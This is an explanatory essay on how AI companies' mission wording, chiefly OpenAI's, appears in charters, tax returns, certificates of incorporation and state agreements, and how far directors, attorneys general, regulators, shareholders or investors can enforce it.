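# "Safe and beneficial": mission wording in AI company charters and filings, and what it commits a company to

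## Where a mission is written down and who can enforce it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) usually publish a mission statement, a short public description of what the organisation is for, and it usually promises something to the public at large. The best known is from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, whose stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". AGI has no agreed meaning, but OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Three competitors, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, word their missions differently. A mission statement creates no legal duty by itself. Whether anyone can hold the company to it depends on which document the company put it in and on the law that applies to that document.

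OpenAI has put its phrase into four different kinds of document. Most people will have seen it in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the company published on its website in 2018. A company can normally rewrite or take down its own web pages whenever it likes. OpenAI has less freedom with this one, because in a 2025 agreement it promised California's attorney general that its for-profit company would publish the Charter. That promise gives a reader who believed the Charter no right to hold OpenAI to it.

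The phrase is also in a tax return. A US tax-exempt organisation has to describe its mission every year on Form 990, the public return it files with the Internal Revenue Service. Fortune (2026) reviewed all of the OpenAI nonprofit's returns and found that the wording had changed; the 2024 return has the "all of humanity" version. An officer signs the form under penalty of perjury, so a deliberate falsehood there is an offence. But the entry only reports a mission, and OpenAI can reword it the next year without anyone's consent.

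A certificate of incorporation carries more weight. A company files it with its state when it is founded, and it binds the company's directors. Its purpose clause states what the corporation is for. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* bases its criticism of OpenAI's restructuring plans on the nonprofit's purpose clause, which contains the phrase and rules out "the private gain of any person". Since October 2025, the same mission has also been in the certificate of OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that the nonprofit controls. Directors who want to change a certificate must publicly file a formal amendment. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* urged OpenAI to put more detail in the certificate for that reason, since filing makes commitments "public and durable", though how durable they are depends on who has the votes to amend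 it.

Finally, a mission can be written into an agreement with a state. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) uses the phrase "safe and beneficial" in a recital about California's pool of talent. Recitals are the introductory "whereas" paragraphs of an agreement, and they don't normally oblige anyone to do anything. The binding part is a numbered paragraph that makes the for-profit company's mission identical to the one in the nonprofit's certificate. OpenAI must also give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in that mission. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where the attorney general can sue to enforce the agreement.

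The wording is no more precise in the agreement than on the web page. A judge who had to decide whether a product launch "benefits all of humanity" would have very little to measure it against, so the relevant law is mostly about directors' duties and who can enforce them, rather than what the phrase means.

### Nonprofits and the charitable purpose

A nonprofit corporation can charge for its services and run a surplus, but it has no owners. The law dedicates its assets to its charitable purpose, so it can pay staff and suppliers a fair price but can't pay anyone a dividend. *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, an essay in The Flaw, quotes OpenAI's 2015 certificate, under which the company's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purpose and no part of its income or assets may benefit a director or any other private person.

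Nonprofit directors have the same basic duties as other directors, care (informing themselves before they decide) and loyalty, but they must be loyal to different things. Under the California agreement, OpenAI's nonprofit board owes its duties to the nonprofit, the mission and the public beneficiaries. A director who steered the organisation to suit an investor could breach the duty of loyalty even if the organisation grew richer.

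A shareholder can sue when directors betray shareholders, but a charity's beneficiaries are usually too many and too vaguely defined to act for themselves, so American law has the state attorney general act for them. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) her office identified OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere. The form OpenAI (2017) used to register there requires a charity to register within thirty days of receiving assets.

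Everyone else mostly has to ask an attorney general to act. In April 2025 the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025) argued to California's attorney general that OpenAI was violating its charitable trust, and asked for a transfer of the charitable assets to one or more independent nonprofits. OpenAI (2025) wrote to the attorney general in May that the nonprofit would keep control and that the new for-profit company would have the same mission. Neither California nor Delaware ordered a transfer. Both negotiated with OpenAI instead, and in October 2025 both agreed not to object to the recapitalization, the usual name for OpenAI's change from a nonprofit controlling a limited liability company to a nonprofit controlling a public benefit corporation. The petitioners got only part of what they wanted. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*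 (2025), whose signatories had opposed the plan, called the outcome contrary to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

According to the same statement, the main limit on this kind of enforcement is that an attorney general's power over charities covers the nonprofit but doesn't automatically extend to a company in which the nonprofit owns shares. Under OpenAI's first proposal, of December 2024, the nonprofit would have had no control over the for-profit company, and only the company's shareholders could have acted if it ignored the mission. Under the final version, the nonprofit appoints the for-profit company's directors and has approval rights over its safety decisions, so an attorney general can at least ask whether the nonprofit's board is using those powers faithfully.

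### The Delaware public benefit corporation

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware even if they operate elsewhere, so its corporate law matters far beyond the state. The Delaware General Assembly created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. A PBC is a for-profit company that can pay dividends to its shareholders and list on a stock exchange. The special rules for PBCs take up only a few pages of the Delaware Code, under *Public Benefit Corporations*.

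To become a PBC, a company must name one or more specific public benefits in its certificate of incorporation and identify itself as a PBC in the certificate's heading. A public benefit can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on some category of people, communities or interests other than the shareholders in their role as shareholders. The effect can be artistic, medical, religious, technological or of some other kind. No official checks whether the benefit is ambitious or resembles the mission on the company's website.

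That makes the drafting important, because the directors' duty attaches to the benefit in the certificate. The nonprofit scholar Alnoor Ebrahim made a version of this point about OpenAI to Fortune, arguing that neither the foundation's mission nor the company's refers explicitly to safety, and that it will therefore be hard to hold the boards accountable for it. (OpenAI's PBC does have a separate rule that directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, which answers part of this worry.)

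Section 365 requires the board to manage the company in a way that balances the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit. It doesn't rank or weight the three, so a board could let the public benefit dominate, or let it count for rather little, and claim to have balanced either way. The text does seem to rule out giving it no thought at all. Not For Private Gain objected to OpenAI's conversion on this ground in May 2025, arguing that a PBC's directors have no primary duty to the mission unless the certificate adds one.

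The test for a board is lenient. A decision about the balance satisfies the directors' duties if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A plaintiff who challenges the substance of the decision must therefore show that no sensible person would have approved it, not just that it was mistaken or that most sensible people would have decided otherwise.

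Two further provisions weaken the duty. Directors owe no duty to the beneficiaries as such, so a person whom the company harms cannot sue on the ground that the board gave that harm too little weight. Unless a director has a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules on exempting directors from damages and reimbursing their costs. Since most companies adopt those protections, a director who got the balance wrong would be unlikely to pay for it personally. In principle, a court could still order the company to act differently.

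A PBC must also send its shareholders a statement at least once every two years. The statement must set out the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board chooses the objectives and standards and makes the assessment itself. The public has no right to see the statement unless the certificate or bylaws provide for that. OpenAI has promised more in its agreement with California, which requires a public report at least once a year.

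Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and only those with a large enough stake. Together the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. As a casebook on H2O, an open library of legal textbooks, points out, a traditional corporation has no such minimum for suits that shareholders bring on the company's behalf. How high the bar is depends enormously on whether the company has gone public. Take a private PBC worth $850 billion, roughly the valuation that the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) gives for OpenAI. Two percent of that is $17 billion, which only a handful of its biggest investors could muster. On the day it listed, a group with $2 million of stock would qualify. A stock market flotation, which critics tend to see as a threat to a company's mission, would therefore also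 multiply the number of people able to go to court over it. (Whether those people would want to is another matter. A shareholder who sues over the balance may well think that the board cares too much about the public.)

No court is well known for having held a PBC's directors liable for balancing competing interests badly, though an obscure case may exist. This is weak evidence that boards have all behaved well, because the 2% ownership threshold keeps most shareholders from suing and the lenient legal test leaves the rest with little to argue.

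Dropping PBC status has also become easier. Under the 2013 act, a company needed the approval of two-thirds of its shares to drop the status or change its public benefit, but Delaware removed that requirement in 2020. Section 363 now covers only mergers that involve nonprofits, and ordinary corporate law governs the rest. The board proposes an amendment to the certificate, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. A company that wants its mission to be harder to change has to add its own safeguards. OpenAI's PBC cannot amend the article that states its mission without the nonprofit's written approval, and Anthropic has given a body of financially disinterested trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to elect a majority of its board.

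### Customers, investors and contracts

Consumer-protection law applies to all AI companies. Most of the law described so far is irrelevant to a company that is neither a nonprofit nor a PBC, and none of it helps a customer who believed a company's promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the states have similar statutes. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The agency does not have to show that the company meant to mislead them.

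A mission statement alone fits this test poorly. Consumers cannot check whether a company benefits all of humanity, and probably few people subscribe to ChatGPT because of the phrase. The statement becomes more useful to a plaintiff once the company attaches it to a claim about the product. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's law on deceptive trade practices. In describing OpenAI's safety marketing, the Florida Attorney General cited a web page that gives the mission and then calls safety "core to our mission". The suit does not rest on that sentence. It also makes allegations that a court can test, including that OpenAI assured parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and promoted the chatbot for managing health care without disclosing that it makes mistakes. The mission sentence provides context, as evidence that OpenAI offered safety as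 a reason to trust the product.

Eight states, including Iowa, Arizona and Montana, filed their own suit against OpenAI in October 2026, again over what the company told people about its product. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) describes accusations that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and had harmful conversations with vulnerable users.

The FTC has so far only gathered evidence. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported the investigation on September 30, citing an unnamed source. On October 14 the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena it uses to collect material before any lawsuit. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), a spokesperson confirmed that the subject was potential consumer-protection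 violations but declined to say more. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26. A spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received such demands as well. No public account of the demands mentions mission statements. If the FTC is interested in them, they would most likely fall under the request for marketing materials.

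Investors have a separate remedy in securities law, which makes a company liable for misleading them about material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would care about. Claims over mission-like language usually fail because courts treat vague, upbeat statements as "puffery", too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. The litigation against the bank Goldman Sachs is a useful comparison, though the statements at issue were, if anything, less vague than "benefits all of humanity". Shareholders sued over statements such as "Our clients' interests always come first" after accusations that the bank had hidden conflicts of interest in its mortgage deals. In 2021 the Supreme Court told lower courts to consider how generic the statements were when deciding whether they had affected the share price, and in 2023 an appeals court ruled that the investors could not proceed as a class.

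A company takes on more legal risk as its statements about safety become more specific, because a claim that a particular committee reviews every model before release is either true or false. The risk is higher still in an S-1, the registration statement a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. People who buy those shares can sue over a material misstatement in the S-1 without proving that the company intended to deceive them, and the legal protection for listed companies' predictions does not cover initial public offerings. Careless wording about safety would therefore cost a company most in its S-1.

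The remaining general route is a contract, which a company can use to protect its mission from its own investors. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed a company whose members had a financial interest in OpenAI's for-profit arm, opens with a boxed warning that the duty to the mission takes precedence over any obligation to generate a profit, that the company may never make a profit, and that it may reinvest all its cash flow in research without owing the members anything. An investor who signed the agreement would struggle to complain about a costly decision made for the sake of the mission. But the clause gives no rights to the public, who did not sign it, and the parties to a contract can generally agree to change it.

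California has added a more direct rule for safety documents. SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), this has already affected what OpenAI is willing to write. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and with European rules, and the group considers it a watered-down version of OpenAI's existing Preparedness Framework. The older document commits OpenAI to work with outside evaluators, while under the new one OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". If the group is right, attaching a penalty to published promises has made them easier to enforce but weaker.

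### A delay that costs $500 million

Suppose that a company has a new model ready and its safety staff want three more months of testing. The delay would cost $500 million in lost sales. The staff put the chance of a serious incident at 1% if the company releases now and at close to zero after the extra tests. An incident would cost the company $20 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, and would cost people outside the company another $80 billion that they would never recover. So the expected loss from releasing now is $200 million for the company and $800 million for everybody else. (The numbers are invented, and real boards would have far less confidence in theirs.)

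In an ordinary Delaware corporation, the directors must act for the long-run benefit of the shareholders. They may consider harm to outsiders to the extent that it also hurts the company, and the $200 million already includes that. On these figures, a delay would lose the shareholders $300 million. The board could probably delay anyway, because courts defer to directors who are informed, disinterested and acting in good faith, and this board could reasonably argue that the estimate is uncertain and that a scandal might do lasting damage to the brand. At a 3% risk, the company's own expected loss would be $600 million, and delay would benefit the shareholders too. The directors should not record in the minutes that they are giving up $300 million of shareholder value purely to protect outsiders. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the controlling directors of Craigslist, the classified-advertising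 site, who had defended a takeover barrier largely as a way to preserve the company's community-minded culture.

If the same company were a PBC, its directors could openly count the $800 million and record in the minutes that the total expected loss from releasing was $1 billion, twice the cost of the delay. They would have to weigh the outsiders' interests in some fashion, but they could still choose to release. An informed and disinterested board could decide that the 1% was too pessimistic, or that giving hospitals and laboratories access three months earlier was itself a public benefit, and a court would very likely let that decision stand. The PBC form thus does much more to protect a board that delays than to restrain one that releases.

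A nonprofit that ran the project itself would have no shareholders to lose $500 million. The money would matter only for the charitable work it could fund, but it could fund a great deal, so the directors would not always have to choose delay. They would have to decide which choice better served the charitable purpose, and if they released early to please a commercial partner, the attorney general could take them to court.

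OpenAI now combines a for-profit PBC with a nonprofit. Under the rule on safety decisions, the PBC's directors should reason about this choice much as the nonprofit's would, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no pushback. The financial cost of those delays is not public.

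## OpenAI's mission in its tax returns, 2016 to 2024

OpenAI's nonprofit has described its mission in every annual return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) since its first, for 2016. The returns are the only place where OpenAI restates its mission on a fixed schedule, so they are the easiest place to see when the wording changed. They drew news coverage in early 2026, after readers noticed that the return for 2024 had dropped the word "safely" from the mission.

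### What the IRS asks for

The IRS asks for the mission twice on Form 990. On the front page, an organisation briefly describes its "mission or most significant activities" and can choose which of the two to highlight. In Part III, which covers the year's accomplishments, it describes only its mission, as given in its mission statement or otherwise adopted by its governing body. An organisation whose board has never adopted a mission should write "None", so an accountant shouldn't be composing the answer at filing time.

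OpenAI has generally put the same text in both places. According to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (Form 990) for 2022, the accounting team reviews the form with the company secretary and the tax preparer, and then the board reviews and approves the whole form. In earlier years, a finance committee of the board approved it. If this is accurate, directors had the chance to read every version of the mission before it went to the IRS, though they could have approved the form without debating that sentence.

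The form has no question about whether the mission statement has changed since the previous year. The closest question is about significant changes to the organisation's governing documents, which include changes to its purposes under the IRS's instructions. OpenAI answered no to that question in its 2018 return, the first in which it cut part of its mission text. That answer is consistent with the cut, because the purpose clause in a certificate of incorporation can stay the same while the description in the tax return changes. Readers therefore have to compare the returns to see the edits.

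### Whether the answer has legal weight

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison copied the mission statement from each year of OpenAI's tax returns into git, software that tracks changes to a file, so that every edit shows up (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). He also wrote that the statement has "actual legal weight", because the IRS can use it to judge whether an organisation is sticking to its mission and deserves to keep its tax exemption.

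Deleting "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement has no obvious tax consequence. OpenAI's nonprofit is exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which sets two main tests. The organisation's founding documents must limit it to exempt purposes such as charity, science or education, and it must operate primarily for those purposes, without passing its earnings to insiders. The IRS judges the first test from the certificate of incorporation and the second from what the organisation does with its money and staff. A mission statement can help an examiner interpret those activities, and a charity that gave its mission as enriching its founders would risk an examination. But no rule makes the exemption depend on keeping the previous year's wording or mentioning safety. An organisation that develops a technology for the public's benefit can qualify without promising to do it safely.

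OpenAI's original application for exemption probably counts for more than any single return. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that the nonprofit told the IRS in 2016 that its goal was to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". An exemption depends on the facts in the application, and an organisation can't rely on it after a material change in its purposes or methods that is inconsistent with exempt status. The IRS would look for a move away from charitable work, so a shorter description of the same work wouldn't be enough.

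OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary posed a greater tax risk than its mission line. In a note near the end of the 2022 return, OpenAI wrote that it controlled the subsidiary through its general partner, that the partnership's terms gave exempt purposes priority over the other participants' profits, and that any contract with the nonprofit had to be at arm's length or more favourable to the nonprofit. An examiner would care far more about whether those statements were true than about the mission line.

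The officer's signature under penalty of perjury adds little, since an aspiration is hard to state falsely. *Openai Inc*, ProPublica's public index of the returns, describes Form 990 as an "information return", which I think is the right way to see it.

The return's main readers are donors, journalists and state officials, and California requires charities to send the state a copy each year. An attorney general or a plaintiff could quote an old mission line as the organisation's own signed account of its purpose at the time. The IRS has never publicly challenged any of OpenAI's wordings, but its examinations are confidential, so the lack of a public challenge is weak evidence that it found them acceptable.

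### Six wordings in nine returns

The table gives the mission text from all nine returns. The text for 2016 and 2018 comes from Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* and a companion page, which republish the data OpenAI filed electronically. The text for 2017, 2019 and 2021 comes from Willison and from *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), Fortune's review of the returns.

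| Tax year | Stated aim | Wording on safety | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | "advance digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" | "help the world build safe AI technology" | First version, with a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
| 2018, 2019 | Same | Same | Cut the sentence on community and sharing |
| 2020 | Same, but "benefit humanity" only | Same | Cut "as a whole"; "We think" became "OpenAI believes" |
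| 2021 | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Rewrote the aim; made OpenAI the builder |
| 2022, 2023 | Build general-purpose AI "that safely benefits humanity" | As in 2021, plus "safely" | Added "safely" |
| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None | Cut everything else |

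In all eight returns from 2016 to 2023, OpenAI described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and said it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". It removed both commitments from the 2024 return, along with the references to safety.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have written the first version specifically for the tax authority. The opening sentence matches OpenAI's launch announcement of December 2015, and OpenAI submitted nearly all of the text to California when it registered there as a charity.

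In its 2018 return, OpenAI cut a sentence about building AI "as part of a larger community" and openly sharing its plans and capabilities. An officer signed that return in November 2019. By then, the promise to share capabilities no longer described what OpenAI was doing. It had set up a for-profit subsidiary, taken $1 billion from Microsoft, and spent most of the year withholding the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse.

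The 2020 edit, which removed "as a whole", was the smallest. The phrase perhaps ruled out benefiting one part of humanity at the expense of another, but little was lost because the text kept the line about wide and even distribution. Further down the same return, in its report on the year's work, OpenAI gave its mission as developing "Artificial General Intelligence that benefits humanity". The return, which an officer signed in November 2021, contained two versions of the mission, and the second was close to the sentence that would replace the first.

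OpenAI rewrote nearly all of its mission statement in the 2021 return. OpenAI would now build and deploy safe AI itself, whereas the old text left room for other people to build it with OpenAI's help. The mission had been to advance the technology in the way "most likely" to benefit humanity, and it was now to build AI that benefits humanity. Here too the practice came before the wording, because the 2020 return had already reported GPT-3 and a private test in which selected developers built apps on OpenAI's models. A schedule to the 2021 return, OpenAI's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), has a filing date of November 15, 2022, fifteen days before the release of ChatGPT.

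The word "safely" first appeared in the mission line in the 2022 return. That return also had the strongest safety language of the series outside the mission line. In its account of the year's work, OpenAI wrote that its related organisations were "legally bound" to pursue the mission, which included following "uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit" without regard to profit incentives.

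The mission line stayed the same in the 2023 return, but in that year's version of the sentence about related organisations, OpenAI stopped after the word "mission". The part about safety and profit had gone. Sam Altman signed the return on November 13, 2024, a year before the deletion that made the news. Willison, Gioino and Ebrahim all discuss the mission line and none of them mentions this earlier cut, though it concerned what bound the for-profit side of OpenAI. (The obligations themselves were in the subsidiaries' own agreements, and rewording a tax return does not alter those.)

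Altman signed the 2024 return on November 17, 2025, which was the extended deadline and twenty days after OpenAI completed its recapitalization. The heading has the nonprofit's new name, OpenAI Foundation. So although the return covers 2024, when the old structure was still in place, its mission line is the one the organisation was using in late 2025.

The new mission line in that return omits "safely", but the word still appears further down. OpenAI wrote that it formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 because of the importance of building AI "that safely benefits humanity", and it ended its account of the year by looking forward to "safe, effective, and productive" AI.

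### Correcting the press record

Gioino reported that "safely" had been in every earlier filing, but it was in only two of the eight, those for 2022 and 2023. All eight contained the phrase "safe AI technology". The error makes it look as if OpenAI deleted a founding word, when it had added "safely" only two returns earlier. The 2024 return is still a break, because it was the first whose mission line didn't mention safety at all.

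Gioino's headline figure of six changes in nine years is also one too high. Her list contains six versions, which means five changes. Willison's edits also come to five, in the returns for 2018, 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2024.

The nonprofit that files these returns remains tax-exempt, although Gioino also described the 2024 return as the last in which the company claimed that status. After the recapitalization, some commentators wondered whether the nonprofit had become a private foundation, a category with stricter rules. The tax scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still qualifies as a public charity. Its status affects the record of the mission because private foundations file a different form, which has no mission question.

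### What the deletion shows about OpenAI's priorities

Ebrahim, who teaches at Tufts University, noticed the change while reading the 2024 return. He wrote about it in an essay for The Conversation, which Tufts republished as *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. He argues that charities know Form 990 is public and use it to signal their purpose. OpenAI removed its commitments on safety and on financial return just as it became a more conventional business. It had a strong reason to please investors, because $6.6 billion it raised in late 2024 would have become debt if it had not restructured. Ebrahim also cites a report by the technology newsletter Platformer that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team. He concludes that the changes "explicitly signal" that the company now ranks profit above product safety.

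He blames OpenAI's board for abandoning safety and the attorneys general of California and Delaware for allowing it to do so. He thinks other structures would have served the public better. When the California health insurer Health Net became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators had it transfer 80% of its equity to a nonprofit foundation. The Philadelphia Inquirer is a public benefit corporation owned by a nonprofit institute.

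The most important reply is that OpenAI had used the short sentence in the OpenAI Charter since 2018, and the phrase is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, also gave the mission in almost the same words in *Built to benefit everyone* on October 28, 2025, before Altman signed the return. On this view, OpenAI merely brought its tax return into line with its other documents, a possibility Ebrahim does not discuss.

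OpenAI maintains that its mission has not changed. Gioino quotes a passage in which the company explains that it "rephrased" its mission, planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI", and was still serving "the same goal". The passage appears to come from a December 2024 post about OpenAI's history. If so, it can't be a response to criticism of a return that Altman signed eleven months later. But it suggests that OpenAI already regarded the short sentence as its mission. Ebrahim acknowledges that OpenAI's website still describes the mission as requiring progress on capability, safety and positive impact together.

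The alignment explanation accounts for the new wording better than for the timing. The Charter's sentence had existed since 2018, yet OpenAI kept a separate text in its tax returns through 2023 and continued to edit it, even adding "safely". Then, in its autumn 2025 recapitalization, OpenAI agreed with California that the for-profit company would have the same mission as the nonprofit. After that, a longer version in the tax return would have looked odd, particularly one that disclaimed any need for financial return. This fairly mundane explanation is compatible with part of Ebrahim's complaint, because OpenAI and the two states did settle on a version that leaves out safety.

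It is harder to accuse the attorneys general of having missed something. Ebrahim notes that there is no indication whether California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, knew about the removal. Bonta could not have seen the signed return when he announced the agreement, because Altman signed it almost three weeks later. But he had negotiated an agreement based on the short mission, so he knew which words OpenAI would use.

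Ebrahim also overstates the nonprofit's loss of power when he infers from its 26% stake that it gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. As he points out himself, the nonprofit appoints all of the for-profit company's directors, so its control exceeds its share of ownership. His concern about overlap between the two boards is stronger. When he wrote, all but one of the directors sat on both, and it is hard to see how they would oversee themselves.

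The earlier edits help somewhat in judging what the deletion means. OpenAI dropped the promise of openness after it had become less open, and it began to describe itself as deploying AI after it had started doing so. It kept the clause about financial return while Microsoft's investment grew from $1 billion to more than $13 billion. The wording has tended to change after the company's conduct did, often years later, so the 2024 edit is poor evidence of a new decision to care less about safety. The edit could reasonably be read as reflecting an earlier shift in priorities, but whether that shift happened has to be judged from what the company did. That evidence is mixed, since OpenAI set up its safety committee during the year the return covers.

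### The return for 2025

The nonprofit's return for 2025 was due in mid-November 2026, and The New York Times reported on it on December 1. The coverage has been about the foundation's finances. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the foundation valued its holdings at the end of 2025 as about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. A year earlier, before the recapitalization gave it shares in the new company, it had reported total assets of $14.7 million.

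Published accounts of the 2025 return do not quote its mission line, and ProPublica's index stops at 2024. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, comes closest, reporting that a spokesperson had earlier described the mission as ensuring that AI benefits all of humanity. The OpenAI Foundation's website gives the sentence from the 2024 return with only trivial differences. The 2025 return very probably has the same sentence, and anyone can check by asking the foundation for a copy, which federal law requires it to provide.

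## OpenAI's certificates of incorporation and the 2025 agreement with two states

OpenAI can change the mission wording in its tax return every year without anyone's approval, but the nonprofit's directors have to act within the purpose clause of its certificate of incorporation. That clause has had two versions, from 2015 and 2020, and only the 2020 version includes the phrase "benefits all of humanity". In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware based their agreements with OpenAI on the 2020 wording.

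### The purpose clauses of 2015 and 2020

OpenAI filed its original certificate in Delaware on December 8, 2015, three days before it publicly announced itself. A copy is attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) in California's charity registry. After some standard language about charitable and educational aims, the certificate gives the corporation's specific purpose as funding the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology. It promises that this technology "will benefit the public" and that OpenAI "will seek to open source" it "when applicable". The corporation is not organized "for the private gain of any person".

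The words "safe", "humanity" and "general intelligence" do not appear in OpenAI's original certificate of incorporation. The certificate described OpenAI as a funder of AI research, although OpenAI hired researchers and did the work itself. In August 2017, OpenAI sent California the certificate along with a registration form, on which it wrote that it wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology", but only the certificate bound its directors.

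The open-source promise was weak. "Seek to" requires only an effort, and "when applicable" lets the directors decide when the promise applies. The ban on private gain was much firmer, because another article of the certificate required that, if OpenAI dissolved, its remaining assets go to another tax-exempt nonprofit or to a government for a public purpose.

The board could also rewrite the purpose on its own, because under the original bylaws the directors are the corporation's only members, and the members vote on any change to the certificate. The main outside check is charity law, which limits how far a charity can redirect assets it holds for an existing purpose.

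OpenAI amended the certificate on April 23, 2020, according to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes law professors, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees. The purpose became "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and the ban on private gain stayed. The corporation's purpose had been to fund research, and now it was to bring about a result, whoever built the technology. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the goal that way in a 2019 interview, saying that it "isn't to be the ones to build it". The new purpose is much more ambitious and much harder for a court to apply. A judge can tell whether a charity is funding AI research, but it's far less clear how a judge would decide whether directors are ensuring something about a technology that may not exist yet.

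The phrase doesn't mention safety either, but the rest of the clause probably does. In its 2025 announcement, the Delaware Department of Justice described OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". This looks like a paraphrase of the full clause. If it is, the certificate treats safety as one of the means of achieving the mission, and Ebrahim's complaint that the mission omits safety applies more to the short sentence than to the certificate, which binds the directors.

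The phrase was in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation for five and a half years before it appeared in the mission line of its tax return. The return for 2020, which an officer signed nineteen months after the amendment, still gave OpenAI's goal as advancing digital intelligence. The certificate's phrase first appeared in the return that Altman signed in November 2025. OpenAI deleted "safely" from the mission line in that return, and the words it substituted already bound its directors.

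Both Delaware and OpenAI have dated the phrase too early. Delaware said in its announcement that OpenAI had this mission when it incorporated in 2015, and OpenAI told the court in Elon Musk's lawsuit that it had had "one mission" since its founding. The founders may well have had something like it in mind, since their launch announcement includes a goal of benefiting "humanity as a whole", but they did not put it in the certificate.

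### The capped-profit structure of 2019

As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations. In 2019 it decided it would need billions of dollars for computing power. A nonprofit can't sell shares, so OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Many charities own businesses, but OpenAI expected this one to become much larger than the charity, so it added some unusual rules.

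OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion, and everything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI reserved the governance of AGI for the nonprofit, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. In May 2023 Altman told Congress that this structure kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission.

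OpenAI chose not to become a PBC in 2019. Asked why on the forum Hacker News, Brockman replied that the company had needed to "custom-write rules", such as a fiduciary duty to the OpenAI Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit. OpenAI is now a PBC, and it has neither the fiduciary duty to the Charter nor the capped returns.

In its 2023 Aestas agreement with investors, OpenAI warned that they might never see a profit and stated its mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". Because this wording explicitly includes safety, it is a little more demanding than the certificate's phrase, which a reckless project could satisfy if it happened to turn out well.

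### From the December 2024 plan to the recapitalization

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it would turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would become a shareholder and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Press reports put the nonprofit's stake at about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company depending on the valuation. OpenAI argued that under the existing structure the nonprofit could not easily do more than control the for-profit company.

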